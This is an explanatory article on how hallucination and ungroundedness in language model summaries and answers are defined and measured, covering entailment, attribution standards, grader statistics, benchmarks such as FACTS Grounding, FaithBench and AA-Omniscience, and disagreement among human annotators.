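# Measuring Ungroundedness and Hallucination in Language Model Summaries and Answers

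## What it means for a response to be grounded in its source

Language models often summarise or answer questions about documents that a user supplies or a search step fetches. The document or documents the model is supposed to rely on are the source, and the text it produces is the response. A response may contain statements that the source does not support, written so fluently that nothing alerts the reader. Researchers usually call such statements hallucinations, and they have built many tests to count them. The tests do not all define support in the same way, so two figures both labelled "hallucination rate" may measure different things.

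### Claims and verdicts

Suppose the source is a short notice from a town council that on 4 March it approved a bridge repair, which will cost £2.1 million and start in June. A model summarises the notice as follows: the council approved the repair in March, and the work will cost £2.4 million, take a year and start in summer.

A claim is a single statement in a response that a reader can check on its own, and this response contains four. The notice supports the first, because if the council approved the repair on 4 March, it approved it in March. The notice contradicts the second, because the repair cannot cost both £2.1 million and £2.4 million. It does not include how long the work will take, so it neither supports nor contradicts the third. The fourth follows only if the reader adds a fact missing from the notice, that June falls in summer in Britain.

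A claim is grounded if the source supports it, and ungrounded if the source contradicts it or does not contain it. Two of the four claims are ungrounded by this definition. A judge who does not allow the fact about June would count three.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write S ⊨ c when a source S gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and S ⊨ ¬c when the source contradicts the claim. A response is ungrounded if it contains at least one claim for which the source lacks sufficient evidence (S ⊭ c). Missing evidence is a weaker condition than contradiction. For example, the source doesn't support the year-long repair, but doesn't contradict it either. A test that counts only contradicted claims will therefore usually find fewer ungrounded claims than a test that also counts unsupported ones, and will never find more.

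Some sentences need no support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark from Google for answers based on long documents. Some of the grading prompts the researchers tried sort every sentence under one of four labels. Given a context in which apples are red and bananas are yellow, "Bananas are green" is contradictory and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. "Enjoy your fruit!" falls under a fourth label, for greetings, opinions, questions and disclaimers. If the bridge summary ended with an offer of further help, and that offer were counted as a grounded claim, the ungrounded share would drop from two in four to two in five, even though the summary's claims about the bridge had not changed.

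### Entailment

These verdicts depend on entailment. In the wording that became standard, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats, a text T typically entails a hypothesis H when "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2005) made entailment a task for computers, in which systems had to decide whether a short news passage entailed the hypothesis paired with it. For grading, T is the source and H is a claim from the response. Entailment runs one way only. "On 4 March" entails "in March", but a source that gives only the month does not support a response that names the day.

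This is deliberately looser than logical proof. One passage in the 2005 data mentions a shootout at an airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as true because very probable inferences count. However, the guidelines required the text to entail the whole hypothesis, so a hypothesis with even one part that a reader cannot infer is marked false.

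*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) examines several logical definitions of entailment and gives counterexamples to each. Under strict implication, a self-contradictory text implies everything, so a source that gave two different dates for the same vote would ground any response. Strict implication also rejects the step from "There are Algerians in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France", since Paris could conceivably belong to another country. The paper's own definition still relies on a human reader but adds stricter conditions. The inference must run from what the text (T) states to what the hypothesis (H) states, so bad grammar in T does not entail that its author is not a native English speaker, even if most readers would guess so. A typical reader must also be justified in drawing the inference, which matters when readers commonly jump to a conclusion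 that the text does not warrant.

The Paris case resembles the claim about summer. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini assume common background knowledge, so under their definition June supports "summer". One of the grading prompts from Jacovi and colleagues allows world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial", and careful judges could disagree about whether knowing when the British summer falls is trivial.

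The 2005 challenge allowed only two answers, entailed or not. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) labelled sentence pairs for entailment, contradiction and independence, which correspond to supported, contradicted and not mentioned. This three-way task is usually called natural language inference (NLI), and many automated methods for judging support grew out of models trained on it.

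### One property under several names

Researchers use these terms inconsistently, and "hallucination" has changed meaning the most. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, through summarisation, to a broad current use, where it means any fluent statement that is factually wrong. For summarisation, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the document does not support, whether the span distorts the document (intrinsic) or adds to it (extrinsic). Liu and colleagues propose a narrower rule that rates each claim true, false or unknown against a stated reference and treats a response as a hallucination only if it contains a false claim.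 The £2.4 million is a hallucination under both definitions, but the year-long repair is one only under Maynez and colleagues' definition, because Liu and colleagues' rule would rate it unknown.

Faithfulness, also called groundedness, means that a response agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. "Factual consistency" usually means this too, despite the word "factual", and Jacovi and colleagues call their measure of grounding a "factuality score". Factual accuracy instead means that a response agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. If the council's notice had a misprint and the repair really will cost £2.4 million, the second claim in the summary is factually accurate but still unfaithful.

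Attribution is the term with the most careful definition behind it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, complained that researchers on hallucination used inconsistent terms and rarely published instructions that others could reuse. Their remedy is a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A sentence *s*, in its context and at a given time, meets the standard if four conditions hold:

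1. The system provides, along with *s*, some identified part *P* of a body of text or data.
2. A reader can interpret *s* in its context.
3. The meaning of *s* in context, written out in full, is a declarative statement that stands on its own.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", with *s* in its written-out form.

The third condition matters because some answers cannot be checked against a source as written. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers that he was 25. To be checked, "he was 25 years old" must be written out as the statement that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released. A passage that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports that statement, though the reader has to subtract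 one date from the other. Questions fail the third condition, so the definition does not cover them, and Rashkin and colleagues left their treatment to later work.

Annotators make the judgement in two stages. They first read the output without the source and decide whether they can interpret it. They then see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the output. The source is withheld at first because people who can see it tend to fill in what an ambiguous sentence must have meant. Annotators judge the output as a whole, so one unsupported span is enough to fail it. The bridge summary fails because "According to the notice, the repair will cost £2.4 million" is unsupported, regardless of how one judges the part about June.

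AIS uses the same label for claims that contradict the source and claims the source doesn't mention. A wrong price and an unmentioned duration are both "not attributable", though a reader would probably want to know which had occurred. AIS also doesn't assess whether the source is true, because Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and leave its quality to separate measures.

### Why word overlap gave way to measures of support

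For years the standard automatic score for a summary was ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. It was easy to compute, and it tracked whether a summary covered roughly the right material. But replacing the correct figure of £2.1 million with £2.4 million in an otherwise perfect summary barely changes the score.

Maynez and colleagues measured the problem by collecting five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles (four from models, one from the BBC) and having three annotators mark unsupported spans. ROUGE scores had a rank correlation of between 0.16 and 0.20 with the human judgements of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement. The probability of entailment, from a model trained on natural language inference (NLI) data, had a correlation of 0.43. One model's summary stated that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith"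 had won the London mayoralty, when the article was about Zac Goldsmith becoming the Conservative candidate. It still scored 45.7 on one version of ROUGE, higher than two of the four other models' summaries of that article. The BBC summaries used as references were also a poor standard because journalists add things they know, and all three annotators agreed on at least one unsupported word in 76.9 percent of them.

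A correlation of 0.43 is only moderate, and entailment also has a loophole. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a model could score perfectly by copying it. Still, entailment at least compares the response with the right text, its source. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Who Judges the Judge?* that overlap scores are now widely considered insufficient for measuring groundedness, and that researchers increasingly use language models as judges.

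Valjakka and colleagues list several recent studies that still use ROUGE to label answers as hallucinated or not. In their own test, even with a cut-off tuned on the test data, ROUGE missed 83 of the 153 answers from one model that a human annotator had marked as hallucinated. The annotator judged whether answers were factually correct, not whether the source supported them, so the figure shows only that word overlap is also a weak measure of correctness.

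### The steps of an evaluation

A grader is any automated method that judges whether a response is grounded. Some graders are small models trained for this task, and others are general language models prompted to do it. A typical evaluation with a grader has five steps, which FACTS Grounding illustrates.

1. **Choose documents.** Jacovi and colleagues use 1,719 requests by human writers, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They publish 860 and keep the rest private, so that developers cannot tune their models to the whole test.
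2. **Prompt the model.** Each model under test receives the document, the request, and an instruction to use nothing but the document.
3. **Grade.** Three language models each decide whether every claim in the response is grounded or needs no grounding. One ungrounded claim fails the response.
4. **Add up.** The score is the percentage of responses that pass, averaged over the three graders. An eligibility check, which tests whether a response addresses the request at all, removes credit for empty or evasive answers.
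5. **Rank.** The models go into a table in order of score.

The benchmark is now one of four in a larger suite. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages each model's accuracy over the public and private requests, and then over the four benchmarks, to get one overall score.

Many evaluations report failures instead of passes, using a hallucination rate, which is the share of responses or claims that a grader marks as ungrounded. The rate means little unless readers know whether it counts responses or claims. The bridge summary alone has a rate of 100 percent by response and, if June counts as summer, 50 percent by claim.

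### Scoring the grader

The third step is only as reliable as the grader, so researchers compare graders' judgements with those of humans. Suppose ten models have each summarised the bridge notice, and human annotators find eight of the summaries grounded and two ungrounded. Grader A flags both ungrounded summaries and, wrongly, two grounded ones, while Grader B flags none.

| Statistic | Meaning | Grader A | Grader B |
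|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of ungrounded items that the grader flags | 2/2 = 100% | 0/2 = 0% |
| Specificity | share of grounded items that the grader passes | 6/8 = 75% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of sensitivity and specificity | 87.5% | 50% |
| Precision | share of flags that are right | 2/4 = 50% | undefined (no flags) |
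| F1, ungrounded class | see below | 67% | 0% |
| F1, grounded class | see below | 86% | 89% |
| Macro-F1 | average of the two F1 scores | 76% | 44% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall for one class. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of items the grader correctly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. For Grader A and the ungrounded class, the F1 score is 4 / (4 + 2 + 0), or 67 percent.

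Accuracy doesn't distinguish these two graders, even though Grader B is useless. When most responses are grounded, a grader that marks every response as grounded will have high accuracy, and its accuracy will rise as the models being tested improve.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that precision and macro-F1 have a milder form of the same problem, because both depend on the mix of items in the test set. If Grader A, with the same error rates as before, grades 100 summaries of which only four are ungrounded, it flags all four, plus 24 of the 96 grounded ones. Its precision falls from 50 to 14 percent and its macro-F1 from 76 to 55, while its balanced accuracy stays at 87.5. In a simulation of 100,000 cases, Collot and colleagues used each statistic to choose one of three graders, then checked whether the chosen grader was the one that best ranked a set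 of models. They chose the best grader 75.2 percent of the time with balanced accuracy, 70.7 percent with macro-F1 and 67.5 percent with plain accuracy. They drew the graders' error rates at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, which includes graders worse than chance, so the gaps between the statistics may well differ for realistic graders.

The choice of statistic affected which grading prompts were selected for FACTS Grounding. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each of three models from 2024, using a set of responses they had classed as about 87 percent grounded. With one prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 85.5 percent accuracy but caught only 12.9 percent of the ungrounded responses, for a balanced accuracy of about 56 percent. With a prompt that checked the response one span at a time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower accuracy of 77.8 percent, but it caught 79 percent of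 the ungrounded responses and its balanced accuracy was about 78 percent. Jacovi and colleagues selected prompts by macro-F1 and so avoided the Gemini prompt. For Claude, however, macro-F1 was slightly higher for a different prompt than for the span-by-span one (70.2 against 68.9), and the selected prompt missed 45 percent of the ungrounded responses. Selecting by balanced accuracy would have kept the span-by-span prompt, which scored about 78 percent against 72 percent for the other.

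## Why being faithful to the source differs from being factually accurate

Even a grader that never made a mistake would only establish whether a response agrees with its source. Most readers also want to know whether the response is true. A response can be faithful but false when its source contains an error, or true but unfaithful when the model adds a correct fact that the source leaves out.

Suppose again that the council's notice misprints the cost of the bridge repair, which will really be £2.4 million, and that the work will start in June and take a year, though the notice gives no duration. Claims about the repair can then fall into any of four groups:

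| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The council approved the repair in March. | The repair will cost £2.1 million. |
| Unfaithful | The repair will take a year. | The repair will start in May. |

The £2.1 million claim is faithful to the notice but false. The model copied the notice correctly, so a resident who relies on the summary will have the wrong price. The claim about the duration is correct, but nothing in the notice supports it. The £2.4 million figure is also correct and unsupported, but using it corrects an error in the notice instead of adding information.

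If everything in the source is true, faithful claims are also accurate, except in the rare case where a very probable inference turns out to be wrong. Any claim that contradicts such a source is false. But a claim that the source does not mention may be true or false, and reading the source cannot settle which. A grader that has only the source and the response therefore cannot measure accuracy. If the grader is a language model, it may still confuse accuracy with faithfulness by accepting a true claim that is in its training data but not in the source.

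### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The usual reference in summarisation for the distinction between faithfulness and factual accuracy is the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues. Few researchers had measured either property at the time. The study calls a hallucination intrinsic if it combines terms or ideas from the document in a way the document does not support, and extrinsic if it brings in material from outside the document.

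Maynez and colleagues show both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in summaries of an article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London. One model called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". This is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but never connects them in that way. Another model dated the election to 2016, which is extrinsic because the article does not give the year. The year is correct, so this is also what Maynez and colleagues call a factual hallucination. The article neither confirms nor rules out that Khan had been mayor, so an intrinsic hallucination does not have to contradict the source.

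The annotators who marked unsupported words also labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. In a second stage, three annotators judged whether the four models' 1,869 hallucinated summaries were true, and could use the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to check. The researchers left out the BBC's own summaries because they presumed them to be true. The table gives percentages of each writer's 500 summaries, and the last column is calculated from the published totals.

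| Writer of the summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN (recurrent network) | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TCONVS2S (convolutional network) | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| TRANS2S (Transformer) | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BERTS2S (pretrained Transformer) | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not tested |

Every model hallucinated in more than 70 percent of its single-sentence summaries, mostly by adding material. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. This figure is probably a little high, because they counted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed, so disputed summaries counted as erroneous. They also told annotators that a summary contradicting its article is not factual. Under that rule, a summary that corrected the council's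 misprint to £2.4 million would count as false, so the study measures true additions but not true corrections.

Much stronger models have since replaced all four, and the 90 percent figure should not be assumed to hold for them. BERTS2S was the only one of the four that was trained on a large body of general text before being trained on summaries, and it added true information most often. Maynez and colleagues attributed this to its background knowledge. Two years later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, found that much of the hallucinated content in summaries agreed with world knowledge. To separate true from false additions of names and other entities, they built a detector that compares how probable an entity is with and without the source. As models learn more, a growing share of their additions would probably be true, which would make a count of unfaithful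 claims a worse guide to the number of false ones.

Even in 2020, a faithfulness score was not a good guide to factual accuracy. One entailment score had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness but only 0.26 with judgements of factual accuracy.

### Tests that have no source

Some widely quoted hallucination rates come from tests in which the model gets no document and answers from memory. One such test is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Since there is no source to be faithful to, "hallucination" here means giving a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained at the launch that a test that rewards right answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages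 models to guess.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the current version, 1.1, on 27 October 2026. It has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It then added new questions and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores on the main measure fell by 2 points on average but by a median of only 0.6, so a few models must have dropped much further than the rest. Artificial Analysis warns that the two versions' scores are not directly comparable. A test of factual accuracy also compares answers with a text, the answer key, which can be wrong, as these revisions show.

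A language model sorts each answer into one of four classes: correct (C), incorrect (I), partial (P) or not attempted (N). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page describes three measures, which come to:

- accuracy = C / (C + I + P + N)
- hallucination rate = I / (I + P + N)
- net score = 100 × (C − I) / (C + I + P + N)

Correct answers do not appear in the denominator of the hallucination rate. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, and a model that gets nearly everything right can still have a very high one. Take two invented models that each answer 100 questions, with no partial answers:

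| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 20 |
| Incorrect | 9 | 8 |
| Not attempted | 1 | 72 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 9/10 = 90% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Net score | 81 | 12 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 9/99 = 9% | 8/28 = 29% |

Model A has nine times the hallucination rate of Model B, although the two give almost the same number of wrong answers. An answer from Model A is still more trustworthy, since 9 percent of its answers are wrong, compared with 29 percent of Model B's. The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, which Model A nearly always does and Model B rarely does.

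If *a* is accuracy and *n* is the net score divided by 100, the hallucination rate is (*a* − *n*) / (1 − *a*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. It therefore fails to answer about 21 questions in 100 correctly and gives wrong answers to about 12 of those, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57 percent. (Because the published scores are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.) Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest published rate, 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, which is probably a very small model judging by its name, has the third-lowest, 8 percent. A model can have a low hallucination rate despite low accuracy if it declines to answer often enough.

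Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, before the change of version, that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post first gave rates of 12.2 percent for Sol and 4.2 percent for Astra, which OpenAI changed the same day to 9.4 and 2 percent. Artificial Analysis's rate for Astra is about 25 times OpenAI's revised one. Rates that far apart are very unlikely to come from the same questions and the same denominator, and neither should be read as the share of Astra's summaries that contain an unsupported claim.

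### Models that are good at one and poor at the other

If faithfulness and knowledge were really one ability, the same models would lead on both. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published in December 2025, allows a direct comparison because it includes a closed-book test alongside the grounding test. The closed-book test has 2,104 questions on subjects that many users ask about. Every answer is in Wikipedia, which its designers assume all the models saw in training, and they kept only questions that a set of open models had found hard. These are the percentages for five of the 15 models:

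| Model | Grounding in a document | Closed-book knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth of 15 models on closed-book knowledge but second from last on grounding. Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked ninth on knowledge but second on grounding. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about two points either way, so chance does not explain gaps this large. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between knowledge and grounding scores is about 0.28, which is weak, though 15 models are too few to estimate it precisely.

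Both scores combine different kinds of failure. A response can lose credit on the grounding test by failing the eligibility check, so o3 may have added material from memory, misread its documents or not properly addressed some requests. On the closed-book test, accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals. GPT-5 mini gave no correct answer to 84 percent of the questions, but this would be much less dangerous to users if it had said "I don't know" than if it had invented answers.

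These models are a year old, and developers have since replaced most of them. Newer results support the same conclusion, but less directly. In Artificial Analysis's October 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best net score on AA-Omniscience v1.1, while Muse Wonder Full led on GDP.pdf, which tests answers based on long professional documents. Artificial Analysis explains that the GDP.pdf grader checks answers against a list of criteria, without access to the documents. The grader could therefore easily miss an unsupported extra claim. The test measures how well a model uses a document, which is only part of staying faithful to it.

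### Law, medicine and news

Whether faithfulness or accuracy matters more depends on what the reader needs the response for. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs to know what the witness claimed, including the false parts, because those may decide the case. If a model corrected them without saying so, the summary would be more accurate but useless to the lawyer. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a legal benchmark with 120 tasks across 24 areas of practice, makes faithfulness a condition for any credit. Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the documents supplied with the task, and work that contains a material hallucination scores zero even if it meets every other criterion. Harmless additions are presumably allowed, since only material hallucinations are penalized this way. Legal research also needs accuracy, because a brief that faithfully repeats a colleague's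 memo will be wrong if the memo relies on a judgment that a higher court has overturned.

A medical summary needs to be both faithful to the record and factually accurate. If a patient's record wrongly lists an allergy, a faithful summary passes the error to the next doctor. If the record gives no dose for a drug and the summary supplies the usual one, that dose may be right for most patients but dangerous for this one. MLCR-AA, a test of answers from long and fragmented medical records, is graded more leniently than the legal benchmark. According to Artificial Analysis, an answer passes if a majority of three graders find that it is complete and does not contradict the record. By that wording, an invented dose could pass if the record gave none. The rule sensibly lets an answer explain medical terms, but it seems too lenient for a summary that a doctor will act on.

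News readers mostly care about what happened, so accuracy usually comes first. Journalists routinely add background, and Maynez and colleagues point out that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. But a summary labelled as one outlet's story also attributes its contents to that outlet, so adding a claim, even a true one, misrepresents what the outlet reported.

### Whether to penalise a true addition

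In 2020 researchers had no consensus on whether hallucinations are ever acceptable in a summary. Maynez and colleagues held that they are if they make for better summaries that are true to the document and its background knowledge. Their results offer a good argument for this view. Only 23.1 percent of the BBC journalists' summaries pass a strict test of faithfulness, which puts the journalists behind both BERTS2S and PTGEN. Yet PTGEN, which falsely named "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as mayor of London, had intrinsic hallucinations in 19.9 percent of its summaries, against 7.4 percent for the journalists, and hardly any of its additions were true. A measure that ranks PTGEN above the journalists misses something that readers care about. However, the BBC sentences were written as introductions to the articles, not as summaries, so they often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't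 repeat.

The main reason to penalise true additions is that they are hard to check. A reader with the source can quickly verify a faithful claim, but can't tell a true addition from a false one without researching it from scratch. Additions can also go out of date. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, which a journalist might summarise with the words "President Obama". That was correct while Obama held the office, but a model that relied on old training data to make the same kind of addition about a current office-holder could easily be wrong. In tests such as FACTS Grounding, the prompt restricts the model to the document, so even a true addition breaks the instruction.

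Penalising additions also takes far less work than checking whether they are true, because annotators need only the source to judge faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues needed another 5,607 judgements (three for each of the 1,869 summaries) to find out which unfaithful summaries were nevertheless true, with web searches where the article didn't settle the matter.

Requiring summaries to be faithful may exclude fewer true additions than it seems. For each article, Maynez and colleagues chose the summary with the highest probability of entailment from those written by the four models. Compared with always using BERTS2S, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9 to 31.5 percent, while the share that were unfaithful but true fell only from 7.8 to 7.1 percent. However, those models were weak and made few true additions, so the loss might well be larger now.

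The stricter rule seems right when the prompt restricts the model to the source or when the reader will treat the response as a record of what the source contains. For general summaries, where background information is welcome, it would be better to count claims the source contradicts separately from claims it doesn't mention, and to check whether the unmentioned claims are true.

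## Borderline cases and disagreement among human annotators

People who agree to score only faithfulness can still disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Suppose the council's notice about the bridge contains more detail. A government grant will pay £1.4 million of the £2.1 million cost, and the approval lapses unless the government confirms the grant by May. Engineers expect the bridge to close for three weeks. The council leader comments, "The bridge is safe, as long as lorries stay off it."

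| Type of case | Text in the response | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | The grant covers two-thirds of the cost. | Grounded | Grounded |
| Rounding | The repair will cost about £2 million. | Ungrounded: the figure differs | Grounded |
| Ordinary inference | Drivers will need another route. | Ungrounded: the notice mentions no other route | Grounded |
| Background knowledge | The work will start in summer. | Ungrounded | Grounded |
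| Stronger wording | The bridge will close for three weeks. | Ungrounded: an expectation has become a fact | Grounded: readers know that plans change |
| Weaker wording | The bridge may close for three weeks. | Ungrounded: the notice is more certain | Grounded |
| Clipped quotation | The leader said, "The bridge is safe." | Ungrounded: the condition is missing | Grounded: the leader used those words |
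| Misleading omission | The council has approved the repair. (The response leaves out the grant deadline.) | The response fails, because readers will think the matter is settled | Grounded |

### How annotators have treated such cases

Exact sums cause little trouble because they follow with certainty from the figures, but rounding causes more. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a summary describes a train delay of 2 hours 45 minutes as "almost 3 hours", which the paper labels questionable. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) classes as ambiguous the claim that the average American man weighs "around 198 pounds", where the source gives 197.9. The ambiguous label seems too cautious, since "around" easily covers a tenth of a pound.

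Ordinary inferences are harder to label consistently. An earlier version of the FaithBench paper (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. One source reported 77,984 confirmed "cases" in China and elsewhere in February 2020, and the annotators marked the words "of the disease" as an unwanted hallucination because the source had not mentioned a disease. Another source listed the director and writers of *Finding Dory*, and the annotators marked the word "film" as benign. Nearly any reader would make both inferences, so it is unclear why the annotators marked only the first as unwanted.

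Background knowledge varies from reader to reader. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) discuss an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Golf fans will read that as a paraphrase because they know the winner receives a green jacket, but other readers will find no support for it in the article. Ding and colleagues therefore object that Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution relies on a "generic hearer" without specifying how much that hearer knows.

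A paraphrase can also change how certain a claim is. Ding and colleagues' grading prompt allows wording weaker than the source's but not stronger. This fits entailment, because a source that states something as certain also supports the claim that it is possible. But weaker wording can still mislead. If a leaflet states that a drug interacts with alcohol, a patient who reads only that it "may" do so could decide to drink anyway.

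Ding and colleagues' annotation rules are more lenient about quotations. A summary may state as fact what a clearly identified source claims, but must convey uncertainty if the source is anonymous. This rule works well enough for citations in a scientific paper but works poorly for witness statements, because a named witness can be wrong. Other changes in how strongly a claim is stated are hard to classify. After a bookmaker published an offensive tweet, its spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant". A summary reported that the company had apologised, and Seo and colleagues class this summary as ambiguous.

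A rule can be strict about every claim and still miss clipped quotations and misleading omissions. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) studies summaries made entirely of sentences copied from the source and lists five ways they can go wrong. A copied pronoun may seem to refer to the wrong person, or to nobody. The links between copied sentences may be wrong or incomplete, and the selection may mislead in some other way. A grader that checks claims one at a time will usually pass a misleading omission, because the response contains no unsupported claim. To catch it, someone has to judge what a reader would conclude from the whole response.

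### FaithBench

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarising. They took summaries by ten models from eight families, mostly the smallest version in each family's latest generation. They ran five automated graders, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on these summaries and called a summary challenging if the graders disagreed about it. They kept 115 articles for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging. After removing unsuitable articles, such as those that contradicted themselves or contained stray advertisements, they had 75 articles and 750 summaries.

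Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked suspect spans and gave each one a label:

- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that the article contradicts, or that is neither supported by the article, nor inferable from it, nor true.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that a reader would accept or welcome, because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it.
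- **Questionable:** not clearly a hallucination, so the verdict may depend on who gives it.

A summary with no marked spans is labeled consistent. Any other summary takes the worst label among its spans, ranked from worst to best as unwanted, questionable and benign. Since an addition can be benign because it is true, the labels partly measure factual accuracy as well as faithfulness.

At least two annotators labelled each summary. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements, but could keep their original labels if they were confident. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

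| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent; unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent; benign; unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign; questionable; unwanted | 0.582 |

Bao and colleagues don't give separate figures for the "benign" and "questionable" labels, but they describe agreement on both as low. Before the annotators discussed their labels, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Annotators who have discussed a case no longer judge it independently, so 0.749 is probably higher than two new experts would reach.

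Even a unanimous label can be doubtful. One article mentioned that the Booker Prize was in its 46th year, and a summary dated the shortlist to 2014. According to Ding and colleagues, every FaithBench annotator accepted the date, although working it out requires outside knowledge.

Between 40 and 73 percent of the FaithBench summaries are unwanted, depending on the model, but Bao and colleagues warn that their results hold only for challenging samples. For example, suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and the graders agree about 900 of them, of which 9 are ungrounded. If 50 of the 100 disputed summaries are also ungrounded, the hallucination rate is 50 percent among disputed summaries but only 5.9 percent overall. Choosing disputed summaries also tends to leave out blatant errors that every grader catches, so a model that makes many of them could look better on FaithBench than it should.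 Graders probably score lower on these summaries than on ordinary ones, and the best had a balanced accuracy of only 62 percent.

The labelling rules probably matter too. Ding and colleagues discarded FaithBench's labels and relabelled summaries of some of the same articles, one sentence at a time. They found 3 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences unfaithful, whereas 48 percent of its summaries in FaithBench were labelled unwanted. Summaries in their collection average about five sentences, so if Claude's are typical, at most about 15 percent of them could contain an unfaithful sentence. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the articles and the labelling.

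### Why disagreement limits the validation of graders

Researchers validate a grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so a wrong label can make a correct verdict look like an error. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark whose annotators gave each sentence one of four labels. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77 percent accurate, and labels on which two annotators agreed were about 89 percent accurate.

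Let *h* be the share of human labels that are right and *g* the share of the grader's verdicts that are right. If there are only two possible verdicts and the errors are independent, the grader will agree with the labels in this share of cases:

*gh* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *h*)

With *h* at 0.89, a perfect grader appears to be 89 percent accurate. One that is really 90 percent accurate scores 81.2 percent, and one that is 80 percent accurate scores 73.4 percent, so label errors also shrink the gap between good and mediocre graders. (Accuracy on a simple choice between grounded and ungrounded is probably higher than 89 percent, because some mistakes among four labels would no longer matter.)

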